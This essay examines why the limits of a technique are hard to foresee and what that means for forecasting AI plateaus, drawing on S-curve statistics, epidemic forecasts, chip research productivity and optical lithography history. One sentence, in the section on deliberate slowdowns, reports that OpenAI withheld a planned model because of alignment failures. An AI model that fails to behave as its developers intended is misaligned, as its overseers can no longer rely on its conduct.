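# Why the limits of a technique are hard to see in advance, and what this means for forecasting AI plateaus

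## What does it mean for a technique to reach its limit?

A plateau is a lasting period in which a technology's performance on some stated measure hardly improves. Many technologies have gone through one, and forecasters disagree about whether and when artificial intelligence (AI) will too. Their disagreement is hard to settle, in part because people who work with a technique usually seem unable to tell how far it will go until progress has already begun to slow. Explaining this involves both the shape of growth curves and the way engineers and researchers learn, and it requires distinguishing a few terms that people often confuse in everyday speech.

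A technique is a way of solving a class of problems that people can improve step by step. Boiling food in an open pot is a technique for getting food hot enough to cook, and a thinner base or a stronger burner can improve it. At sea level, however, the water will not get hotter than about 100°C, whatever the burner. That temperature is the technique's limit, meaning the level of performance, on a stated measure, that the technique cannot pass however much effort people put in. The limit depends on the measure, so a cook who measures litres of soup per hour instead of temperature can go on improving for a long time with larger pots and larger flames. A paradigm is a technique together with the shared assumptions and tools of the field that relies on it. In the kitchen, these are the loose lids, the printed boiling times and the habit of taking 100°C for granted. The pressure cooker, which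 reaches roughly 120°C by holding the steam in, is a different technique with a higher limit.

Training large neural networks on text is an AI technique. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts. The paradigm around this technique includes specialised chips, shared test sets and the working assumption that larger networks do better.

### Five causes of levelling off

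If the temperature of a pot on the stove stops rising, the cook has observed a plateau, but the pot may not have reached its limit. At least five causes can produce the same plateau, and they differ in how long it lasts and what would end it.

With boiling water, the cause is a hard bound set by physics. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests some industrial examples: the power of the wind for sailing ships, the transmission capacity of copper wire, and the speed of the electron for semiconductors. Mathematics also sets hard bounds. Any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs a certain minimum number of comparisons in the worst case. People can get past a hard bound only by changing the technique.

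A pot on a weak flame warms more slowly as it gets hotter, because it loses more heat to the kitchen. Research often shows similar falling returns, where progress remains possible but each gain takes more effort. The main figures in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) come from oil refining, where "cracking" turns heavy oil into petrol. The first cracking process, of 1913, cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the petrol yield of a barrel of crude. The processes of 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved on their predecessors by 21.7%, 35.3% and 25.3%. Performance did not improve further after 1942. Returns fell overall, but not smoothly. The 1922 and 1936 processes each gained about 3 percentage points per million dollars, and the 1942 process gained about 1.7. Ayres notes that such data are scarce.

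AI progress can also slow while a technique is still far from its limit, if developers run short of data, chips, electricity or money. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, expects this kind of slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing power. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow tenfold in a year while it is a small part of the budget, but once it makes up half, it can at most double unless the whole budget grows.

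Other observers see no shortage yet but do not rule one out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of a major slowdown from algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but had no confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interprets the same findings as showing that scarce computing power has not held research back so far but might later.

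The fourth cause is the measuring instrument. A thermometer whose scale ends at 90°C will keep reading 90 as the water gets hotter. AI progress is measured with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark saturates when the best models score near its maximum and it no longer separates them. METR's tests of how long a task AI models can complete came close to saturating in 2026. Since May of that year, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. The tests had few hard tasks to begin with, and METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest.

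Finally, people may slow a technology on purpose because they find it dangerous, or because nobody wants to pay for more of it. Thezvi's *AI #188* reported that OpenAI pulled a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in autumn 2026 because of alignment failures (roughly, failures to behave as its developers intended). Such decisions can flatten a chart even where research continues. METR publishes its measurements once a model is public, so a model that a company keeps to itself doesn't appear on METR's curve.

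Only the hard bound is strictly a limit. More money, new supplies, a harder test or a change of mind can remove the other four causes of a plateau, so a forecaster who mistakes one of them for a limit will expect the plateau to last much longer than it has to.

### S-curves, and how one follows another

People usually picture a technique's progress as an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises faster and faster, then more and more slowly, towards a fixed level. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about AI forecasts, explains the shape with an epidemic. Each patient infects a few more people, so the total number of cases at first grows exponentially, by a constant factor in each period. Later, most of the people a patient meets have already caught the disease, so new cases dwindle and the total approaches the number of people who could ever catch it. The point where the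 curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down is the inflection point, and the level it approaches is the asymptote. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to a technology's record uses the asymptote as an estimate of the limit, but that estimate can be very poor when all the data come from the early part of the curve.

In Ayres's account, research follows an S-curve because progress per unit of effort rises and then falls. It rises as the people who enter a new field build up shared knowledge and measuring methods, and falls as they use up the best ideas. The account is plausible, but it doesn't specify when the fall will start. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture warns students that the S-curve is a tool for asking questions, such as which performance measure to plot, and "not a magic forecasting tool".

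The horizontal axis of these charts shows effort in the version that management scholars use, but mostly shows calendar time in charts of AI progress. If researchers multiply their effort every year, a technique with steeply falling returns to effort may still trace a straight line against time. Progress over time also flattens when researchers stop working on a technique, even if it is far below its limit.

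A field can keep improving after one of its techniques has stopped improving, because another technique takes over. Suppose three techniques follow one another at ten-year intervals and reach their limits at 100, 300 and 900 on some measure. Each technique's curve flattens, but the record, meaning the best result from any technique so far, still triples every decade. Someone who saw only the record would take it for one long exponential.

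Furnace temperatures are a real but much less regular case. According to Ayres, bellows-driven furnaces could reach the 1,100°C needed to smelt iron from the late Middle Ages on. Refining iron into steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C, which nobody reached until 1740, and then only in tiny quantities. Henry Bessemer reached it at industrial scale in the 1850s by blowing air through the molten metal, and around 1900 the electric arc furnace went beyond 2,000°C. The record temperature rose greatly over five centuries, but it plateaued for several generations before 1740, because a new technique doesn't necessarily arrive when the old one reaches its limit.

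Sometimes a technique reaches its limit and no successor arrives. Astral Codex Ten describes the world airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of technology, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, the last of which topped out at about 3,500 km/h. No country then had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster, and the record stands. The essay offers this as its author's understanding, not as a worked-out engineering history. On this account, the record plateaued both because one technique reached its limit and because people chose not to pay for a successor.

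### Which technique, on which measure, by when

The claim that "AI will plateau" is therefore unclear until its author adds three things: the technique, the measure and the date.

METR measures AI ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time (or 80% of the time, where stated). It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. METR revised its task set in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week. Any single value is rough. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

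The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model and gives more credit for success on harder benchmarks. The points have no natural unit, but for reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering.

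The choice of measure can determine whether a technique appears to have reached its limit. No model can score above 100% on an exam, so scores on every benchmark must level off as models improve, and Epoch AI draws each benchmark's score as an S-curve against the ECI. A prediction that AI will level off on a given exam is therefore almost always correct, but it gives almost no information about ability. Measures without a maximum score can also disagree. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compares METR's chart, where Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of four hours at 80% success, with the companies' own data on everyday research work. In the companies' data, Naam finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to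 a project, and specialists who know the project work faster, but Naam does not think this explains all of it.

A forecaster also has to define beforehand what counts as the technique. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, language models trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. Someone who predicted in mid-2024 that ordinary language models would fall behind expectations could claim to have been right, but the same prediction about "AI" would have been wrong. Whether reasoning models are a new technique or a refinement of the old one is partly a matter of definition.

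Astral Codex Ten concedes that every exponential eventually flattens, because no process can grow forever. A prediction that a technique will plateau therefore cannot fail unless it includes a date. A usable version would be that before January 2029, no model trained mainly to predict text, with or without reinforcement learning on top, will score more than five ECI points above the best score of January 2027. Readers could disagree with that forecast and check it in January 2029.

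A forecaster who commits to such a claim can call the plateau too early or too late. Forecasters make the first error when they expect a trend to level off too soon. Astral Codex Ten cites United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which kept predicting that the fall would slow while it continued at the same pace. A saturated AI benchmark can lead to the same mistake because its flat line resembles a limit. Forecasters make the second error when they extend a trend past the point where it bends. Ayres recalls that people once expected aircraft to get faster more or less smoothly as engines grew more powerful, until they found how steeply the power needed rises near the speed of sound. Growing budgets make this error more likely because they can keep a trend straight for years while each further step costs more. An early call tends to be proved wrong quickly, when the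 next result passes the supposed limit. It can take much longer to recognize a late call, because the forecaster can take any flat stretch for a pause before the next technique arrives.

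## Why does early data say so little about where progress will level off?

Early data give a poor estimate of a technique's limit, even when an S-curve fits them very well, because a technique far below its limit improves in almost the same way whether that limit is low or high. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain the mathematics, starting with the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve.

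### Where the limit enters the equation

The logistic curve follows from one equation:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is performance at a given moment, and y′ is how fast it is rising. L is the limit, and the constant k is the growth rate that performance would have without that limit. A third number sets the curve's position in time. Forecasters often use t₀, the date of the inflection point, which in a logistic curve comes when y reaches half of L.

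Without the bracketed damping term, 1 − y/L, the equation would be y′ = ky, which describes exponential growth. The damping term is close to 1 while y is small compared with the limit L, falls to one half at the inflection point, and approaches 0 as y approaches L. L appears nowhere else in the equation, so a forecaster can learn L from the data only by detecting that the damping term is less than 1.

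Suppose performance has risen from 1 to 5. If the limit is 100, the damping term has fallen from 0.99 to 0.95, so the growth rate (the rise per year as a share of the current level) has fallen by about 4%. If the limit is 1,000, the damping term has fallen from 0.999 to 0.995, and the growth rate has fallen by about 0.4%. To tell a limit of 100 from a limit of 1,000, the forecaster has to measure a change of a few percent in the growth rate.

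The difference in time is just as small. If performance would double every year without damping, it takes 2.38 years to rise from 1 to 5 with a limit of 100 and 2.33 years with a limit of 1,000, a difference of about 20 days. But the inflection point is then 4.2 years away with the lower limit and 7.6 years away with the higher one.

Measurements of AI progress are much too rough to reveal a small early slowdown. METR's interval for the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so the growth rate at the fast end is 50% higher than at the slow end. A 4% fall in the growth rate would lengthen a doubling time of 130 days by only about five days. The interval also describes an average over the whole period. To detect a slowdown, a forecaster would have to compare growth rates in two parts of the period, and each estimate would be less certain because it would use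 fewer models.

### When perfect data would not help

If noise were the only problem, more data would eventually solve it. Statisticians call a quantity in a model identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. The limit of a logistic curve is identifiable, since three exact measurements at different times are enough to calculate k, L and t₀. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* finds that perfect data would also determine the final size of an epidemic in a more flexible version of the equation, where early growth can be slower than exponential. Both results assume that the forecaster has the right equation.

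Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason to expect an S-curve to be logistic. In a logistic curve, the damping term falls by the same amount with every unit of progress. An epidemic would behave this way if people met each other at random, but they don't. Many other damping terms start at 1 and end at 0, and each gives a different S-curve.

One such damping term is min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. While y is below half the limit L, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so the damping term stays at 1 and growth is purely exponential. Above half the limit, the term falls in a straight line to 0. The table compares this late damping with logistic damping.

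| Level y | Logistic, L = 100 | Logistic, L = 1,000 | Late damping, L = 100 | Late damping, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.50 | 1 |

With late damping, techniques with limits of 100 and 1,000 follow the same curve until they reach 50. Even infinitely many error-free measurements below 50 could not distinguish them. Forecasters would also have no warning of the lower limit, because performance grows at its full rate until 50, the inflection point for that limit.

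Sandberg and colleagues offer this formula as a crude approximation to many real cases. It fits best when whatever eventually stops growth has no effect early on. They mention the spread of new products, where the first buyers are enthusiasts. If enthusiasts behave differently from everyone else, their purchases contain no information about how many other people will ever buy. A shortage of training text could work the same way in AI, since a developer who has used a tenth of the available text has not yet run short.

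In the same paper, Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population split into a group of 10% and a group of 90%. In one epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune. In the other, 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group was immune, but people in the large group took ten days to become infectious instead of one. About 25% of the whole population could catch the disease in the first case, and 99% in the second. The case counts were nevertheless indistinguishable until about day 18, when they diverged sharply, so anyone forecasting from the counts on day 17 should have made the same forecast for both.

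### How the information changes along the curve

Even when growth is logistic, early and late measurements help estimate different parameters. Fisher information measures how strongly the expected data would change if a parameter were slightly different. When the data would barely change, a forecaster can't estimate that parameter well. Sandberg and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which Daly and others applied this measure to S-shaped growth. Before the inflection point, the data depend strongly on the growth rate, k, and hardly at all on the ceiling, L. Data from after that point determine L but add little information about k.

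The formulas in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) allow a rough calculation of the size of this effect. If the starting level and k stay the same, raising the limit by 10% raises performance by about 10% multiplied by y/L, the fraction of the limit reached so far. At 5% of the limit, the difference is 0.5%, which most measurements would miss. It is 5% at half the limit and 9% at 90% of the limit.

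The limit can remain uncertain even after growth passes the inflection point. Sharp and colleagues simulated a coral reef regrowing after damage, using a logistic curve that levels off with about 80% of the seabed covered. They took 30 noisy measurements, half at 2.7 years and half at 6.8 years, and estimated the growth rate and the limit. By the later date the simulated coral covered about 66% of the seabed, well past the inflection point, but the range of plausible values was extremely wide. The estimates improved when they spread the same number of measurements over three dates, including one at 11 years, when the coral had nearly stopped growing.

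### Why fitted S-curves tend to predict slowing now

S-curves fitted to early data tend to err in one direction, placing the slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated another epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve to the case counts at successive dates. The true inflection point came around day 20, but until then each fit placed it close to the date of the forecast, so a forecaster would have repeatedly predicted that the slowdown was about to begin.

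Early estimates of the limit have a matching bias towards twice the current level. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its limit, so if the fit puts the inflection point at today's date, it also puts the limit at twice today's level.

Part of the reason is that in a logistic curve, the growth rate falls only because performance is getting closer to the limit. Suppose a technique was improving at 40% a year when its performance was 1, and at 30% a year when it was 5. The logistic curve that matches both figures has a limit of 17 and an inflection point about two years away. The result would be the same even if the real cause of the slowdown was a temporary cut in research budgets. If the second figure had been 39.5%, the calculated limit would have been 321, and at 40% there would have been no limit at all. Because the yearly gain has meanwhile grown from 0.4 to 1.5, the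 fit cannot put the inflection point in the past, which leaves only the near future.

People who defend S-curves report the same bias. The forecaster Theodore Modis had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves to historical data by the time he wrote *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007). In his experience, a fitted curve levels off as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, whatever the software, and noise in the data makes this worse.

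Exponential fits have the opposite fault. They never predict slowing, whatever the data, because the equation y′ = ky has no damping term. The choice between the two curves therefore determines much of the forecast, and early data cannot show which choice was right because both curves match them well. An S-curve that shows AI progress bending this year, such as those fitted to METR's data, is weak evidence that it is bending. A forecaster can check for the bias with a hindcast, fitting the same curve to only the data available a year or two earlier. If the inflection point also moves a year or two earlier, its position depends on when the forecast is made.

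### How large the errors are

In the best-known attempt to measure the error of logistic fits, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the error in the fitted limit will be below 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.

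An error of 20% would be very good for a technology forecast, but the rule applies only if the data cover half of the curve. A forecaster usually can't check this, because it requires already knowing roughly where the limit is. A technique at level 5 has covered 5% of its curve if the limit is 100, and 0.5% if it is 1,000. The rule also depends on growth being logistic. It is most useful for growth that has visibly slowed, where it supports the claim that S-curves can forecast the last part of a process fairly well.

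Modis forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, correcting for the bias towards low limits, and ten years later his forecast was 18% too low. Critics presented this as a failure of the method. He replied that 18% was within the error he should have expected. That is fair, but it also means that a forecast can be off by 18% even when the method works as expected.

Choosing the wrong type of S-curve adds to these errors. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 models recommended in the literature for forecasting technologies and sorted them into three classes by when their inflection point comes. They then tested the models on simulated data and found that how well a curve fitted the past was an inadequate guide to which model had generated the data. Identifying a class of possible models was easier than identifying the single best one, so they combined the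 forecasts of several models.

The choice of S-curve matters even for a forecaster who has seen the inflection point. A logistic curve inflects at half its limit, but a Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, does so at about 37%. If growth begins to slow at level 50, the logistic curve implies a limit of 100 and the Gompertz curve a limit of 136. Sandberg and colleagues plot four S-curves that are identical up to the inflection point at level 0.5 and differ only in how fast the damping increases afterwards. The curves' limits work out to 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67.

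### What happened with epidemics

Sandberg and colleagues point to the repeated failure of "peak oil" forecasts. Epidemics offer a quicker test of whether we can forecast a plateau from early data, because health authorities publish daily counts and the outcome is known within months. The growth process is also well understood.

In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model of Spain's first COVID-19 wave, including the March lockdown, to the number of active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model fitted these data well, but its 95% range for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. They calculated a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow their growth. Cases peaked around 18 April.

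The forecast could still have been right, since an outcome with a 26% chance is not a great surprise, and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, which the fitted data could not reflect. More usefully, the model shows that an early bend in the curve is not reliable evidence that a peak is coming. In the model, a lockdown slows growth at first whether or not it is strict enough to make cases fall. If it is not, cases go back to growing exponentially at a lower rate, but the early bend looks much the same. A logistic curve cannot represent growth that slows and then continues, so someone who fitted one to the bend would have read it as an approaching limit.

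Castro and colleagues also fitted their model to artificial, error-free data generated from an epidemic that the lockdown would not stop. The fit still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would stop it, and a wide range of future case numbers. They conclude that better data are necessary but not sufficient. The error-free data did help considerably in predicting whether the lockdown would work, since 3% is much closer than 26% to the correct answer of zero.

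Forecasts of other outbreaks mostly improved only around the turning point or after it. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that its method could detect three turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak only five to ten days after they had happened. The last was on 24 May. A curve fitted to data up to 25 May gave a final total of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by early June it had settled near 249, just outside the first range. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that, for Zika in Brazil, the estimated final size settled only once the data reached slightly beyond the turning point.

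Some forecasts were much worse. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, used a logistic model with machine learning and predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the actual total was already at least ten times as high, partly because of further waves that the model did not include.

A turning point can sometimes be predicted shortly before it comes. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the turning point on 13 April. This is a single case, reported by the forecasters themselves, for a city under strict lockdown, and the forecast looked only three days ahead.

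### What knowledge from outside the data can add

All of these results concern forecasters who have little beyond the curve itself. But people often know something about what drives the growth or what will stop it, and Sandberg and colleagues agree that this knowledge can make the future predictable again. They say the safest remedy is not to forecast from fitted S-curves at all, but accept that businesses and governments have to act on uncertain forecasts. Their main advice is to use as much knowledge of the subject as possible.

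Knowing the limit helps most. Suppose again that a technique is at level 5 and doubles every year, and that engineers have established a limit of 100. Logistic damping then puts the inflection point 4.2 years away, and late damping puts it 3.3 years away. Not knowing the shape of the curve now changes the forecast by only about a year. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, a forecaster knows the limit from the start.

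In an epidemic, the size of the population sets an upper bound on L. Let R₀ be the number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune. If people mix at random, a population of P reaches herd immunity after about P(1 − 1/R₀) infections. For an R₀ of 3, that is two thirds of the population. But R₀ is very uncertain in the first weeks of a new disease, when a forecast would be most useful. Sandberg and colleagues are cautious about a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once y passes a third of L. The rule could be trusted only if L came from independent evidence, because an L taken from the fit may be much too low.

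Knowing the growth rate may also help, although the evidence for this is weaker. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from a logistic curve with a limit of 1, all before the inflection point, and estimated the limit 500 times with new noise each time. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its true value. But they had assumed that any limit between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, so a method that ignored the data and guessed this average would have come closer to the true limit. The individual estimates also varied slightly more when the growth rate was known.

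Outside knowledge sometimes helps date the turning point. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and in the Brazilian study local mosquito numbers fell to a low level from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. When the researchers fixed the turning point at an assumed date, their estimates of the outbreak's final size settled as more data came in. The closer the assumed date was to the real one, the closer the estimates were to the true size.

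If nothing is known about the limit, Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating the fitted limit, L, as a lower bound until the inflection point has clearly passed. This corrects for the fit's tendency to put the limit near twice the current level. The correction is appropriate when damping grows steadily or arrives late. If there is reason to think that most of the damping comes early, L is better treated as an upper bound. Modis corrects for the same bias by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest reasonable limit. The fitted date of the inflection point is even less useful than L, because it shows only that the inflection point may still lie ahead.

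Modis also thinks forecasters should ask whether an S-curve is appropriate before they fit one. He looks for something well defined that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, and he expects the forecast to hold only while events are of the same kinds as in the years the data cover. When marketing managers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he answered that the curve already allowed for this if competitors had done it many times during those years. By the same reasoning, a record includes the effect of new techniques arriving only if several successive techniques produced it.

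A good fit cannot replace knowledge of what sets the limit. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* describes small balls of tumour cells that grow in a laboratory until they reach a stable size. Logistic and Gompertz curves both fit simulated data on this growth very well, but neither includes the factors that set the final size, such as the supply of oxygen and nutrients. Predicting how more oxygen would change that size requires a model that includes oxygen.

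## Why does a limit stay hidden from the people who work with a technique?

People who work with a technique misjudge limits in both directions, expecting too much of some techniques and too little of others. They do this even though they know far more about the technique than a fitted curve can show, which ought to make its limit predictable. A lens designer, for example, knows why the last lens fell short, and a research manager knows what the last improvement cost.

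### How rising effort hides falling returns

As the first section explained, growing effort can keep a trend steady even as the returns to that effort fall. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

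In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treated the growth rate of chip density as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. They took this growth rate to be a constant 35% a year. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly educated workers. This estimate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth did not speed up, productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year.

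These figures imply that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. An engineer could easily miss a change of that size over two years, especially in an industry that was hiring and meeting its targets. Looking only at one company's budget could also mislead. Intel's research effort rose 347-fold on the same kind of calculation, but mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Its budget therefore reflected the company's growth more than the difficulty of shrinking transistors.

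The factor of 18 is uncertain. Other ways of counting the industry's research gave factors between 8 and 26, and the true increase would be smaller if the early records leave out more spending than the later ones. The finding that research productivity fell also depends on counting every doubling as the same amount of progress. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is still the right question for a forecaster who wants to extend an exponential trend. They also found that productivity fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and that it fell in more than 85% of the individual firms they examined.

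Progress slows once research effort stops growing. If the number of chip researchers had been frozen and their productivity had kept falling by 6.8% a year, growth in chip density would have dropped from 35% a year to about 18% within ten years. If productivity falls only as researchers use up ideas, it would have fallen more slowly, and growth would have dropped to about 21%. Either way, a chart of chip density would have shown no sign of the slowdown before the freeze. The fall in productivity would not have shown where the limit was either.

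### How one constraint hides another

Most techniques depend on several parts working together, and the part that lags behind holds back the rest. The historian Thomas Hughes called such a part a reverse salient. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he explains that he first heard the term in a lecture on the First World War, where it described a German bulge into the French line at Verdun on which the French then concentrated their forces. In Thomas Edison's electric lighting system, the reverse salient was the bulb's filament, which did not last long enough. Edison could not develop the rest of the system until he solved that problem.

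Hughes stresses that a reverse salient "has to be behind something", so an engineer can recognize one only by comparing it with the other parts. The comparison shows which part is holding the system back today, but not which part will do so in ten years. Suppose a system has three parts, which allow performance of 10, 40 and 100, and it performs only as well as the weakest. As engineers improve the weakest part, the whole system improves until performance reaches 40. Then progress stops, because the second part has become the constraint. Nothing in the performance record before then depended on the second part. This is one way the late damping described in the previous section can arise.

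Engineers can and often do test the other parts separately. But to find the next constraint, they have to guess how those parts will be used in a system several times better than any that exists.

Once Edison had lamps that worked, his direct-current system could grow, and its growth exposed a different weakness that no test of filaments could have shown. Distributing electricity at low voltage cost too much beyond a certain distance. *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap* (Dedehayir and Mäkinen, 2008) describes how Edison replaced two wires with three and tried storage batteries and different arrangements of generators. These measures helped, but only a different technique, alternating current, removed the problem.

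Dedehayir and Mäkinen also measured how far one part can lag behind another, by comparing computer games with the processors that ran them from 1996 to 2006. Throughout that period, games needed less speed than the processors offered, by up to 2,300 megahertz. They also lagged behind graphics chips, and that gap kept growing. While games left so much processor speed unused, a limit on it would not have held them back, and game developers had little reason to look for one. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

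### Why the list of known workarounds is too short

Falling returns and hidden constraints lead practitioners to expect too much of a technique. They expect too little when they foresee a constraint but see no way around it, often because nobody has looked for one yet. Engineers mostly work on whatever is holding them back now. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how problems with generators, transformers, bulbs and motors each drew many inventors and businesses once they blocked the next step. Few people are paid to remove a constraint before it blocks progress, so a list of remedies written at that stage will leave out those that people find later under pressure.

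Competition can create the same pressure. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites earlier research on home iceboxes, which improved dramatically once they had to compete with electric refrigerators. Gas lighting improved so much in response to electric light that it nearly bankrupted Edison's company. Both techniques had been capable of more than their makers had got out of them, though the improvements weren't enough to keep them from being replaced.

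Henderson studied optical lithography, the technique that prints circuits on computer chips. Chip makers coat a silicon disc, or wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist, then shine light through a patterned mask to project its image onto the resist. Finer patterns make circuits run faster and cooler. The machines of the late 1960s printed features 10 to 15 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry in 1987 and 1988, and collected data on every commercial development project since 1962. She found that experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977.

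They had good physics on their side. The finest detail that a lens can project follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the quality of the lens, the resist and the rest of the process. Machines at the time used light with a wavelength of 0.436 µm, and experts doubted that anyone could go far below 0.240 µm. They took k₁ to be about 1 and the largest practical NA to be 0.167. Under those assumptions, the smallest possible feature was about 1.4 µm, and any finer pattern would need X-rays or electron beams.

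The figure of 0.167 rested on three assumptions. First, the machines then in use focused light with mirrors, which were very difficult to build with a larger numerical aperture (NA). Second, glass lenses could have larger apertures, but experts considered lens-making a mature science with little left to discover. Third, chip makers wanted the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp, to be three times as large as the smallest feature. Depth of focus equals 0.5 × wavelength / NA², so it shrinks as the aperture grows, and its ratio to the smallest feature is 0.5 / (k₁ × NA). With k₁ at 1, a ratio of three requires an NA of no more than one sixth, or 0.167.

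All three assumptions failed within about a decade. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that chip makers would widely accept them. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made advances in lens design that took years to reach their Western rivals. As machines approached the supposed limit, chip makers worked harder to keep wafers in focus and learned to manage with a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature, which allowed numerical apertures of up to 0.50. Better resists and tighter control of production reduced k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The table applies the formula to these changes.

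| Wavelength (µm) | Numerical aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The formula and the shortest wavelength are the same in the last four rows, yet the supposed limit falls to a sixth of its first value. The experts' physics was correct, but they had filled in the formula with numbers that described current lenses, factories and customers, and had treated those numbers as fixed. Henderson's explanation is that, over long periods of gradual improvement, what people learn about components and users becomes so familiar that nobody states it any more, and they mistake current performance for an absolute limit. An engineer who wrote k₁ = 1 was summarizing a great deal of poorly understood information about how a chip factory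 worked.

### What happened to the later limits

By 1994, industry experts had settled on a new limit of about 0.20 µm for optical lithography. Henderson calculated that, at the pace of the time, chip makers would have to replace the technique in their most advanced products within three to four years. In December 2002, Hogan reported in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* that optical machines routinely printed lines narrower than 0.2 µm. Conventional wisdom again held that fundamental change was coming.

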